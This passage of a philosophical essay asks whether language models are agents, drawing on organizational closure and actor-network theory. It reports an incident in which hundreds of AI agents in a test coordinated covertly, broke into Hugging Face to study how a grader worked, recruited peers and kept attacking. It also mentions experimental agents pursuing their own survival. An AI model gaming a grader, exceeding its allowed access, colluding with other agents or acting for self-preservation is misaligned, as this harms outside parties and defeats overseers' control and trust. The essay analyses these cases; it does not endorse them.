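Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether language models are agents, a question Puzio would drop. In their 2025 article in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, they test the models against the three conditions for agency that Tomczyk applied to people and their devices. Their standard example of something that meets all three is a bacterium swimming toward sugar.

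| Condition | A bacterium | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself and sets itself apart from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes its parts and its membrane | People and their tools make and maintain it |
| Normativity: the system's own conditions of existence make some things good or bad for it | Sugar keeps it going and poisons damage it | Its goals come from training and from users, and nothing it does puts it at risk of decay |
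| Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of what it does to its surroundings | It changes course and absorbs sugar | It responds to prompts, though it can partly direct itself by building on its own output |

They judge the first two conditions unmet and the third partly unmet, and conclude that language models are not autonomous agents.

Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through the model, the weights, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. They do not require an agent to have a metabolism. A person's habits also sustain one another, because acting on a habit strengthens it, and they think a network of habits can support a kind of agency that goes beyond biological survival. A language model does not sustain itself even in this way, because answering a question does not change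 its weights.

Part of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence on normativity is that models often repeat a mistake and detect it only if someone asks them to check. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the broader claim that language models cannot evaluate their own output without external signals. This evidence is weaker than it was, because Barandiaran and Almendros themselves report that newer "reasoning" models often have self-checking built in. It also matters little that the models' standards came from outside, because children also learn from other people what counts as a correct sum.

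Proponents of organizational closure have a better argument based on what they call precariousness, meaning that an organism's continued existence depends on its own activity. A bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way starves, but a language model that keeps giving wrong answers keeps running unchanged unless people decide to retrain it or switch it off.

A language model comes closest to meeting the third condition. On its own, a model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it remembers nothing afterwards. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs. Engineers give models similar aids, such as stored notes, written plans and access to other software. A model with these aids can write its own next instructions, so more of what happens originates with the model. Barandiaran and Almendros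 accept this but think it cannot amount to agency while the other two conditions are unmet.

The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*. They argue that an AI system could not maintain itself or make its own hardware, and ask whether the system or its creator would judge if its actions had succeeded. They also hold that any agency a machine appears to have belongs to the people who made it. This last claim is less convincing for cases like Mythos 5. The model's makers are responsible for releasing or testing it, but it is odd to attribute a deception that none of them planned to their agency.

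### What a language model can be instead

Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "interlocutor automata", machines that can hold a conversation without having purposes in it, and compare ChatGPT to a library that talks. They do not conclude that the models are trivial. They use "operation" for what a machine carries out, "action" for what an agent performs, and "task" for anything that can be either, such as summarizing a report. A model's output also follows the patterns of purposeful human writing, so a plan it writes can be good even if the model has no purposes.

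The human user supplies part of the conversation by treating the machine as a partner. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) argues that because the model is not a real speaker, the person has to do more to keep the exchange going.

Barandiaran and Almendros also describe a mixed case, which they call "midtended" agency. For example, a program may suggest the rest of a sentence while someone is writing it, and the writer may accept the words as what they meant. The intention then seems to have formed partly between the writer and the program. This resembles Latour's citizen with a gun, since in both cases a tool changes what a person sets out to do. But the agent is still the writer, who can judge the suggestion wrong.

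They allow that language models with the right additions may deserve to be called "autonomous agents", if the term means only systems that complete a series of tasks automatically. They leave open whether future digital systems could be agents in the full sense.

Barandiaran and Almendros write that "No LLM is an island." Their list of what a model depends on is much like Venturini's and includes the writers of the training text, badly paid workers who help make the models safe, large amounts of energy, and a supply chain that extracts resources. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) agrees that researchers should study the entire circuit in which people prompt a model, interpret its output, check it and act on it.

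The two sides disagree about what this dependence implies. Venturini thinks it puts AI in the same position as people, who are not self-sufficient either. A city needs a vast infrastructure to bring in food and water, and its inhabitants need still more, such as schools and libraries, in order to think. Barandiaran and Almendros would accept all of this, but would add that people's bodies use food to build their own muscle and bone, while no model uses electricity to make the chips it runs on.

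### Who repairs each part

The following simplified example applies the idea of closure to a typical AI service and does not describe any particular company.

| Part | What it does | Who repairs or replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry out the calculations | Technicians, using new chips from a manufacturer |
| Cooling and power equipment | Keeps the chips running | Technicians and equipment makers |
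| Software | Loads the weights and passes text to and from users | Engineers, sometimes with the help of coding programs built on language models |
| Weights | Determine what text comes out | Software restores damaged copies, and researchers train new versions |

The weights fit Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint well. The model's text would be different without them, and they stay the same while the model produces it. The chips are also a constraint, but the electricity is not, because the machine uses it up.

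```
Illustration (an arrow means "helps to produce or maintain")

OUTSIDE                              THE MACHINE

chip makers, technicians -------->   chips
equipment makers, technicians --->   cooling and power equipment
engineers ----------------------->   software

|

| fresh copies

v
researchers, writers,
data workers -------------------->   weights

|
the company, later models <-------------+ text
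```

Nearly all the arrows cross the line between the machine and the people outside it. Those on the left show new parts and repairs coming in. The arrow at the bottom points out of the machine, because the text earns money for the company and may become training material for later models. The cooling equipment protects the chips but cannot make them, so it is no closer to organizational closure than the thermostat in the Antarctic hut.

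Only one arrow stays inside, from the software to the weights. Storage systems commonly keep several copies of an important file and use a good copy to replace a damaged one. Suppose the company puts the model in charge of repairing that storage software. The software would keep renewing the weights, and the model would maintain the software. Each would depend directly on the other, so they would form a closed set on the wording of the 2015 definition. Similarly, a cell's DNA guides the production of enzymes that repair the DNA.

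An organizational theorist could object that neither the weights nor the software can make the disks that store them. That objection isn't enough on its own, because people also need things they can't make, such as vitamin B12. But a person's body uses the nutrients in food to rebuild most of its own parts. In the model's case, the parts that wear out are all hardware, and the loop replaces none of them. It only moves a pattern from a failing disk to a working one that someone else has supplied.

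Soto and Sonnenschein say that a computer's software is independent of its hardware, whereas what an organism does is inseparable from its materials. A company can run the same weights on thousands of machines at once or leave them in storage for a year. If one machine burns out, the model loses nothing as long as a copy exists elsewhere. So it is hard to find any part of the loop that has to keep working in order to last.

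The arrow to later models raises the same difficulty as reproduction in animals. A model that writes training examples for its successor helps to produce the successor's weights, not its own. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a slower route to the same result: people act on a model's advice, and records of their behavior become data for future models. Organizational theorists could say that a line of models maintains itself, as a line of stags does. But they would then have to accept that people still do most of the work of production, by choosing the data, designing the training and paying for it.

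### Adding the people and the firms

If the machine doesn't close by itself, perhaps a larger socio-technical system does. The next illustration includes the company, its staff and its suppliers.

```
Illustration (an arrow means "helps to produce or maintain")

model --answers that customers pay for--> company
  ^                                          |
  |                                          | wages and orders
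  |                                          v
  +--repairs, chips and retraining-- staff and suppliers
```

These arrows do form a circle. Money moves around the circle and gets used up, as food does in a body, so it belongs to the processes. The constraints last longer, and include the company's contracts and routines, its employees' skills and the suppliers' factories. The model's role is like that of the transport protein in the toy cell, which lets in raw material the rest of the cell needs.

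It is less clear that the circle amounts to closure. The company helps feed its engineers, but it did not produce them, and they could leave for a competitor. Chip makers have other customers. If users pay less than the service costs, investors may also have to cover the difference, which is why Venturini's list includes low interest rates. As with the factory that makes Miriam's insulin, the set of things that sustain the model has no obvious boundary.

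Suppose, though, that a generous theorist accepts that the larger system achieves closure. The model would then have a function, namely its contribution to keeping that system going, and the function would belong to the system. The model would be like an enzyme in a cell, rather than the cell itself. A company that replaces an old model with a cheaper and better one has not failed, just as a cell has not failed when it breaks down an old enzyme and makes a new one.

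This way of assigning functions also makes Venturini's worry about advertising more precise. Suppose most of a chatbot's income comes from advertisements, so that the company earns more the longer people keep chatting. Holding their attention would then keep the chatbot in existence, so on the organizational account it would be the chatbot's function within the larger system. Users might still think the chatbot is there to answer their questions, and for them it would be, but a change that made its answers shorter and more useful could count as a malfunction for the company. The donors and users of Akrich's lighting kit were similarly divided.

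### Agents with a budget

An experiment in Japan has tried to make a machine's continued existence depend partly on what the machine does. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents long-term memory, internet access and a limited monthly budget. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to decide what to do next. Every call cost money, and the researchers counted an agent as dead if its budget ran out. They gave the agents no task apart from continuing to exist.

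At first, an agent woke automatically every five minutes and used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its description of itself as a message to the next self that woke. Later, the agents could change the interval themselves. Their attempts to make money mostly went badly. Platforms blocked them, and one reader dismissed their mass-produced posts as "slop". But within about twelve weeks, the group had earned its first outside income.

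Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have created artificial life. People opened the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made technical changes the agents asked for. The researchers had also removed standard instructions that discouraged self-preservation, which makes the agents' interest in surviving less surprising.

An agent that earns money to pay for its computing is like the robot vacuum cleaner returning to its charger, because neither produces its own parts by doing so. Running out of money is also a weaker threat than starvation, since the agent's files would be unharmed and the researchers could revive it by adding more money. The researchers chose what would count as death, much as a homeowner chooses the temperature on a thermostat.

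Each agent writes files of notes about who it is and how it should behave, and the program inserts these notes when the agent next runs. The notes influence what the agent does, including how it rewrites them. Unlike a plain chatbot, the agent is therefore affected by its own activity, which is one of the things Barandiaran and Almendros found missing. If the notes came to support one another as a person's habits do, the agent might have a claim to the kind of individuality that does not need a metabolism, but nobody has shown that they do. The model that turns the notes into behavior also remains as its makers left it.

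Theorists would disagree about such a result. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes strict followers of autopoiesis, who tie autonomy to metabolism, from more permissive organizational theorists, who allow that a machine could maintain itself in other ways. The definition of closure does not mention metabolism, so it seems to favor the second group.

### Skill without self-maintenance

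Many AI researchers would answer that none of this matters to what a machine can do. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that survival is only one example of a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing world. They grant that every existing intelligent agent is an organism, but deny that it has to be. In their view, a program with a complex enough goal and digital environment could be intelligent even if it cared about nothing and only followed instructions.

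In one thought experiment, a language model on a server has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work online, sells software and data processing, and compares the earnings from each. A cooperative human transfers the money and helps the model get into websites that block automated visitors, but contributes no ideas.

This is persuasive as a claim about performance, and the other side mostly grants it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) says that an AI system may gain impressive skill while nothing it achieves is meaningful to the system itself. Barandiaran and Almendros were more cautious about long tasks, because small errors can add up when no person is watching. They gave the example of a cake recipe that ends with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. But Masumori and colleagues note that by 2026 coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex routinely carried out long,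 multi-step tasks. This does not affect the verdict on agency, since none of the three conditions requires skill, and even a bacterium meets them all.

Ma and Narayanan's example also leaves out everything in the two diagrams. They assume in a footnote that computing and energy are so abundant that they cost almost nothing, and the cooperative human handles much of the rest. Under these assumptions, a program can earn money while others maintain it. That is enough to defend their claim about intelligence, but it does not give the program a purpose of its own.

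Some philosophers would call the program an agent anyway. Fourie places Barandiaran and Almendros at the strict end of a range of views. At the permissive end, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that an agent must interact with its environment, be able to change its state without being prompted, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. They do not require self-maintenance, and a language model with memory and tools could plausibly meet all three requirements.

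Barandiaran and Almendros object that such definitions cannot distinguish an action, such as reaching for a bicycle, from an event, such as being blown toward it by the wind. This is a fair objection to minimal agency, which the wind also has, but less fair to Floridi and Sanders, whose requirements the wind does not obviously meet.

Much of this dispute is about the word "agent", but one part could be tested. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that AI agents make up for their lack of purpose with redundancy, by making many parallel attempts, checking their work repeatedly and reasoning at length, which takes a lot of computing. If they are right, a machine without a stake in the outcome should keep needing this extra computing. If later models do the same work reliably in one short attempt, having something at stake probably matters less to performance than Barandiaran and Almendros supposed.

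## Groups of AI agents: who acts and who is responsible

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could exploit flaws in software, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and planned the attack together.

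METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to an improvised message board in about five days. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Each agent was assigned to break into a particular program using a particular flaw. This was impossible for many of the programs, though the test's designers had not intended that.

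Judging by the agents' written reasoning, most joined the attack to learn how the test's automated grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. These figures are rough because METR used AI to sort the motives and had little time to check the results. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but a paper they had read about the test led them to expect the grader to reject answers reached in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check for this, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

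### Crime as the work of a network

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool and should study AI agents as members of society. This revives a call for a sociology of machines that Steve Woolgar, Latour's co-author on *Laboratory Life*, made in 1985. Campedelli borrows generalized symmetry, mediation and translation from actor-network theory, so that a criminologist can give programs the same attention as people and ask how they change the intentions people pass to them. (Riva makes similar use of symmetry in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025), which treats search engines and language models as participants in human thinking.)

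Campedelli concludes that when interactions between AI agents lead to a crime, the crime is "a function of the entire socio-technical network" and not just of what someone programmed or intended. One of Campedelli's examples is the German gasoline market, where pricing programs learned to keep prices high together without anyone telling them to.

The Hugging Face attack suits this approach well, because the goal changed as it passed along the chain:

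1. OpenAI's staff wanted to measure the models' skill, so they gave each agent a program to break into.
2. The agents aimed to pass, and those with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the grader.
3. To fool the grader, they tried to find out how it worked.
4. They hoped to find clues in data stored at Hugging Face, so they broke in.

Callon's account of enrolment also fits. While it was active, one agent handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. It appointed recruiters to find agents willing to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the others. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its promise. At least one agent was a dissident, which judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Tracing the links also brings in the paper about the test. An investigator who looked only at the agents and their makers might have missed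 it.

The break-in was nobody's goal at OpenAI, and no agent's original instructions mentioned it. An actor-network theorist could say that the goal belonged to the whole collective, as Latour assigned a shooting to the citizen and the gun together. That is a fair description of who carried out the break-in. But anyone who describes it by listing the steps takes for granted that something in the chain aims at a passing grade and keeps aiming at it when the task is impossible. Otherwise, one step would not lead to the next.

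Campedelli also relies on actor-network theory less than it first appears. *A Criminology of Machines* takes its definition of agency from Floridi and Sanders, whose standard is stricter. The agents meet that standard but the paper about the test does not, although both are actors in the theory's minimal sense. Campedelli describes dealings between machines as the first kind of social interaction that involves no living thing. Latour would hardly have accepted that description. People were involved here too, since they launched the agents, wrote their tasks and eventually locked them out of Hugging Face.

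Campedelli divides crimes by groups of agents into two categories. In the first, someone designs the agents to break the law, and investigators can trace responsibility to that person fairly directly. In the second, harm emerges from agents that nobody designed to cause it, and responsibility becomes diffuse. The break-in belongs in the second category, but so would a case where the developer ignored obvious warnings. Dividing cases by intent leaves little room for negligence, which is what people usually argue about after an accident.

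### A conscience on loan

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) uses the same theory to direct attention back to people. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out the safeguards they will add once a model develops certain dangerous abilities. Singhal objects that these frameworks, and the laws that build on them, treat a model as the only source of its failures.

Singhal describes a model's judgment as a "conscience on loan", delegated by the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and drafted the principles its developer trains it to follow. Other people set the thresholds for new safeguards. Like Latour's speed bump, a trained model acts for people who are no longer there.

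When a model refuses a request, no contributor could have produced the refusal alone. Singhal calls the refusal a composition, Latour's term for an action in which each participant translates the goal of the one before. The model then becomes a spokesman for people, the reverse of Callon's St Brieuc case, in which people spoke for scallops. When the model fails, those people should come back into view, as a broken projector reminds an audience of its parts and repairers. Singhal thinks that saying the model has "gone rogue" hides them again.

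The conscience fallacy is the belief that a system is safe because someone has installed a conscience in its most visible component. Singhal argues that the frameworks provide security, which means keeping a model within limits its developer chose. Safety would mean that the whole system, including its users, poses no more risk than society will tolerate. Singhal therefore wants incident reports to record who decided, as well as what the model did.

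Singhal writes in a note that the argument needs the theory's vocabulary but not its "broader ontological commitments". This separation works for delegation, because one can agree that a speed bump carries out an engineer's instruction without agreeing that the bump is an actor in the same sense as the engineer.

The idea of composition is harder to use without accepting actor-network theory. Singhal argues that we must look for responsibility everywhere in a network because action belongs to the network as a whole, and that premise is one of the theory's main claims about what action is. The conclusion might hold without the premise, since people can be responsible for what they contributed to a harm no matter who performed the last act, but then the idea of composition adds little.

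Singhal has a good reason, however, for not adopting the rest of actor-network theory. Singhal accepts that a combination of people and things acts but, unlike Latour in his gun example, holds only the people and institutions in it responsible for what it does, each according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. This rule sensibly gives almost no blame to someone whose old forum post ended up in the training data. Generalized symmetry does not support the rule, so Singhal could not have kept both.

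The loan metaphor has a further weakness. Singhal concedes that training transforms the judgments that go into it, and cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code. Its answers to unrelated questions then included the claim that AI should enslave humans. It would be strange to call this a judgment lent to the model by the people who wrote the code. In Latour's terms, the model was a mediator. The more a mediator changes the judgments it receives, the more reason there is to call the resulting judgments its own rather than someone else's.

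### Does spreading agency thin out responsibility?

A full list of what contributed to the break-in would include 1,200 agents, two models, the people who trained them, the designers of the test and the security flaws at Hugging Face. Each addition seems to leave less blame for the rest, and if everything on the list acted, perhaps nobody in particular is responsible.

Other writers on AI have raised this worry without drawing on Latour. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another's behavior. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because its developer could not have predicted what it would do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar gap in the European Union's AI Act. The act assigns duties according to a company's role, but the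 companies that supply the tools agents use often have none of the main roles it regulates.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes furthest, proving within a formal model that once agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold, a serious outcome may have no one who was involved enough and knew enough to be responsible for it.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that what people call agentic AI is human agency delegated to software. The human choices behind that delegation can be traced. Delegation lengthens the delay before a person can check what the software does, but responsibility stays with people.

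According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company had trained the main model in the Hugging Face case for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the tests ran with reduced safeguards. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An internal team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving one another messages. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed within days.

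Training agents to work together is a reasonable choice for an AI company. Resuming the tests looks worse, although the people who approved it may not have known what their colleagues had seen. That is a many-hands problem inside one company, and a reason to hold the company responsible even if no single employee knew enough.

California took this approach in November, when it sued OpenAI. The state claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and of obstructing the investigation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether these claims are true. OpenAI replied that the case concerns a problem facing "every major AI lab" (The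 Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This reply spreads responsibility across the industry. It may be accurate, but each lab could still have prepared for a danger they all face.

The objection also assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that one party's share reduces another's. But if a doctor prescribes a dangerous dose and a nurse gives it without checking, the nurse's carelessness does not make the doctor less responsible. The theorem in *The Accountability Horizon* is a more serious challenge, but its strength depends largely on what knowledge it requires for someone to be responsible. Courts often hold people responsible for what they should have known.

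So tracing the links does not have to weaken responsibility, as long as something else determines how much each link matters. To settle part of this in advance, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that whoever delegates a task, whether a person or an AI agent, should also specify who has authority over it and who is accountable for it. Such a rule would have exposed a problem on the message board, where agents took assignments from other agents that had no authority to give them. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent.

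### Looking for the goal in the model

Engineers need to know what the model would do next time, whoever is to blame for the break-in. According to The Decoder, METR holds that investigators of such incidents should ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and should try to trace the behavior to particular training runs. This research involves looking for goals in the individual model, where a purely relational account would not place them.

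OpenAI did some of this work when it reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model. It found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and that training then reinforced the habit. It also found rare cases of agents improvising ways to communicate, and it believes they were generalizing from other training in which they could work together openly. Both tendencies therefore existed before July.

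About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of that one model. The researchers, fishermen and scallops in Callon's study of St Brieuc had little in common before the researchers tried to bring them together, whereas the group of agents was closer to one set of tendencies repeated hundreds of times. Singhal notes that copies of a model share its defects.

But testing one copy alone could have missed a lot. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined in. To isolate the influence of peers, researchers could run the same model alone and in groups on the same impossible tasks. If single copies attacked outside companies about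 as often as copies in groups, the model would explain most of the behavior. METR's investigation could not settle this because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

Singhal is right that blaming the model can hide the role of the people who trained it. But describing its conduct only as borrowed human judgment can hide a tendency that none of those people wanted. After a car's brakes fail, investigators ask both who designed them and what is wrong with them. OpenAI's decision to lock away the main model made sense as a response to what was wrong with the model, whatever a court decides about who was responsible.

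### Coordination without closure

Gardner and Baulin (2025) distinguish "agentic" systems from "agential" ones in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* Agentic systems appear to pursue goals autonomously. Agential systems produce and maintain themselves, which so far probably only organisms do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were agentic, and joining together did not make the group agential.

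The group had some features of a system that maintains itself. The agents built shared tools and saved copies of their notes on the board. The agent that started the board passed its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then coordinated much of the work on fooling the grader, though other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Messages attracted more agents, which wrote more messages, so the work could continue as members came and went.

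However, the members came from outside the group. OpenAI's staff launched them in batches to take a test. Early on July 12, a large share of them, including the attack's leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the group probably shut them down. The group could not replace them, and the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until July 19, when its staff began to stop the tests.

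The agents that gave up their own chance of passing look a little like cells that destroy themselves for the good of a body. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective." But this collective did not make its members, whereas a body makes its cells and can often replace the ones it loses.

A group can therefore divide up work, recruit members and break into a company without having closure, so closure is a poor guide to how dangerous a group is. Closure also does not settle who is to blame, since bacteria have it and nobody holds them responsible for an infection. The group's lack of closure does show that it had no continued existence of its own for the break-in to serve.

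The purpose of the break-in was not extrinsic in the usual way either, because it was no use to OpenAI and, as OpenAI points out, it did not improve the agents' scores. An organizational theorist could call it a malfunction, since the agents were there to show OpenAI how skilled its models were at a set task and they did something else. That description is correct but incomplete, because the spring at La Halle aux Cuirs malfunctioned by ceasing to do its job, while these agents organized several hundred others to do a different one.

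## Does actor-network theory answer the question of a machine's own function or avoid it?

An actor-network theorist can describe the attack on Hugging Face in detail without asking whether the group of agents had a purpose of its own, and can describe door-closers and language models in the same way. The question may rest on a mistake and should be dropped, or it may be a good question that these theorists have not addressed.

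### The case for dropping the question

Latour's work supplies most of what is needed for an argument that the question is a mistake:

1. An actor has no properties apart from its relations to other actors.
2. A function of its own would be a property that a thing had apart from those relations.
3. So nothing has a function of its own.
4. It is therefore a mistake to ask whether machines lack a kind of function that organisms have.

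According to this argument, neither the thermostat nor the bacterium has a purpose when we consider it alone.

The first premise comes from *Irreductions*, a philosophical treatise that Latour published in 1984 with his study of Pasteur. He wrote that nothing is useful or useless by itself, but only through others. In *Prince of Networks*, the philosopher Graham Harman (2009) takes the treatise to mean that actors consist entirely of their relations. Pasteur, for example, was strong because of the politicians who funded him, his laboratory equipment and the microbes. The relations need not involve people, and Harman quotes Latour's remark that zebras galloping across the savannah are not sorry if we fail to see them.

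In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour writes that "attachments are first, actors are second". On this view, the more attachments an actor has, the more it exists.

Latour was sometimes less definite. In *Irreductions* he also wrote that we can tell whether an actor is an essence or a relation only through a trial, by which he meant a test of what resists what. Even if the first premise is true, the argument still depends on the second.

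### What "of its own" means

Someone who accuses actor-network theorists of evasion can accept that actors have only relational properties but dispute the second premise, that a function of an actor's own would not be relational. Such a function is relational on the organizational account. A heart has a function because it helps to maintain a body that helps to maintain the heart. The word "own" specifies whose maintenance the function serves, and does not imply that the heart would keep its function if everything else vanished.

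Similarly, a woman who has a house of her own has it through a deed, a land registry and neighbors who respect the fence. She still owns it, and it still matters whether she or a landlord does.

A researcher who follows the actors, as Latour recommends, could start from a worn part in a fishing boat's outboard motor or in the rotary motor that turns a bacterium's flagellum. The outboard's propeller leads to a boatyard, a supplier and a fisherman who pays the bill. The bacterium's motor leads to ribosomes inside the same cell, and to sugar that the cell reached partly by swimming. The fisherman's trail also returns to its starting point, because he earns the money for repairs by going out in the boat, but it passes through a person who could sell the boat and take up farming.

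These are all facts about relations, and an actor-network theorist could collect them. Latour's two tests for an actor are whether it makes a difference to what some other agent does and whether some trial can detect the difference. A trial here would be to supply each motor with energy and raw materials, keep outside helpers away, and see whether anything replaces the worn parts. The bacterium will make new proteins and divide in a flask of sugar and salts, but the outboard will wear out even with a full tank of gasoline and a heap of metal beside it.

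The second premise may be true of functions understood as hidden essences, which Latour had good reasons to distrust, but it is false of functions as organizational theorists define them. The argument therefore does not show that their question about a machine's own function is a mistake. Actor-network theory also gives no reason to ignore the answer once a trial has supplied it.

### Replies open to Latour

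Latour could object that "its own activity" assumes a boundary between the thing and its surroundings. "Ins and outs, like ups and downs, are results not causes," he wrote, adding that sociologists should not fix them in advance. Organizational theorists can agree, because they look for a set of parts that depend on one another and draw the boundary around that set, rather than starting from the skin or the casing.

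Latour might also distrust the idea of self-production. *Reassembling the Social* criticizes sociologists who explain why a society lasts by appealing to the power of society, as if it generated itself. Latour contrasts human societies with those of baboons, which must constantly repair their relations because they have almost nothing but social skills to hold them together. People also use walls, locks and documents, and a sociologist who credits "society" with lasting relations leaves these out. "The cell lasts because it maintains itself" would be just as empty an explanation. But the diagram of the toy cell shows what the enzyme and the membrane do for each other, which is the kind of detail Latour wanted from sociologists.

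Latour's best reply is that his theory has a limited scope. He advises sociologists to take nonhumans into account only while their activity connects with social ties. He doesn't ask sociologists to become engineers, and he says that an object which leaves no trace for an observer is no longer an actor. By that standard, a sociologist can ignore a bacterium's repairs until people argue about them. This limit is sensible, because a discipline doesn't have to explain the inner workings of everything it mentions.

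But this reply gives up the dissolving argument, because someone who says the question belongs to biologists is no longer calling it a bad question. A claim about what sociologists should study is enough to defend the theory's silence, but the dissolving argument requires a claim about everything that exists.

Symmetry does not support the argument either. According to Latour, being symmetric means not imposing a difference in advance between human intentions and material causes. He stopped using the phrase "principle of symmetry" because readers took it as an instruction to study humans and nonhumans as matching halves. He cites research showing that two-month-old babies can tell intentional movements from other kinds, and comments that "a difference is not a divide". Symmetry therefore allows differences that researchers find at the end of an inquiry, such as the one between the two motors.

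### Ingold's aphid and grain of sand

Tim Ingold's 2008 dialogue between ANT and SPIDER approaches the same difference through skill. SPIDER, whose name stands for "Skilled Practice Involves Developmentally Embodied Responsiveness", argues that to act is to keep adjusting one's movements to what one perceives. This takes skill, which a creature acquires only as its body grows and develops, so things that never grow cannot act. In a passage that Bråten quotes, SPIDER calls it absurd to put an aphid and a grain of sand on a pair of scales and declare them equivalent.

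ANT describes a spider, a web and some twigs that together make a trap. SPIDER also objects that the web is not one more object in this collection, because the spider spun the threads from its own body and lives along them.

Ingold accepts that living things consist of relations, so he does not dispute the first premise. He objects that actor-network theorists describe relations as links between finished things and leave out growth. Latour could answer that in his later work the attachments come before the actors, and that he never said an aphid was equivalent to a grain of sand. Both answers are fair, but neither explains why it matters that the spider made the silk and not the twigs.

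Bråten adds a third speaker to the conversation, DNA, which complains that both animals overlook mindless mechanisms like itself. DNA has no nervous system, but unlike a grain of sand, it helps to produce organisms. This is a good criticism of Ingold, whose test of attention fits bacteria and plants as awkwardly as it fit the scallop larva. A machine can also be responsive without having grown. A robot hand, for example, can tighten its grip on a slipping egg. Ingold would deny that the hand acts, and an organizational theorist would deny that it has a purpose of its own, but only the organizational theorist has a reason that also covers bacteria.

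Bråten also observes that Latour's examples nearly always include a human mind. They show Pasteur dealing with microbes, but rarely show microbes dealing with one another. This may be why the question of who rebuilds a thing seldom came up, since a cell's repairs involve only nonhumans.

### Harman and the sitting man

Harman rejects the first premise. He denies that a thing is nothing more than its relations, though he admires Latour for treating relations between hailstones and tar as seriously as relations between people and things.

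Harman objects that if a man sitting on a couch is only the sum of his present relations, then sitting there is part of what he is, and it is hard to see how he could stand up. Aristotle made a similar complaint about the philosophers of Megara. Harman also imagines giving up his post as a professor in Egypt to become a carpenter in Iowa. The same person has to leave the first set of allies and join the second. He also objects that two things must already exist, with qualities of their own, before they can enter into a relation.

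Harman supplies Latour's likely answers. The man stands up because nerves act on muscles and a hard floor bears his weight, so we don't need a hidden power of standing to explain it. Earlier allies gave Pasteur whatever qualities he had before he met the microbes. Harman agrees that hidden powers explain nothing, but thinks that something real must survive each change of allies.

This matters for functions because a thing can have a function without performing it, as a door-closer still in its box and a heart in cardiac arrest both do. If a thing is only what it is now doing to other things, then the arrested heart is a different object from the one that was beating, and nothing has failed. Latour could reply that the boxed closer already has ties to a factory, a catalog and an instruction sheet, and that the arrested heart has ties to a body that is dying for lack of blood. For the heart,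 this reply is very close to the organizational account. That account works even if things have no properties apart from their relations, so an organizational theorist can stay neutral between Latour and Harman.

Harman draws his own distinction between a thing's components and its allies. He says he could not exist without his components, such as his organs, but could exist without his allies. This is too simple, since he would soon die without the air around him. The distinction also fails to separate organisms from machines, because an outboard motor has components and allies too. To separate them, we have to ask what produces their components.

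### Latour's modes of existence

Latour himself eventually found networks insufficient. *An Inquiry into Modes of Existence* (French 2012, English 2013) follows an imaginary anthropologist who studies law, science, religion and the economy by tracing networks. She finds herself saying almost the same thing about all of them, that they are made of unexpected elements. To recover the differences, Latour distinguishes fifteen modes of existence, each with its own way of succeeding and failing.

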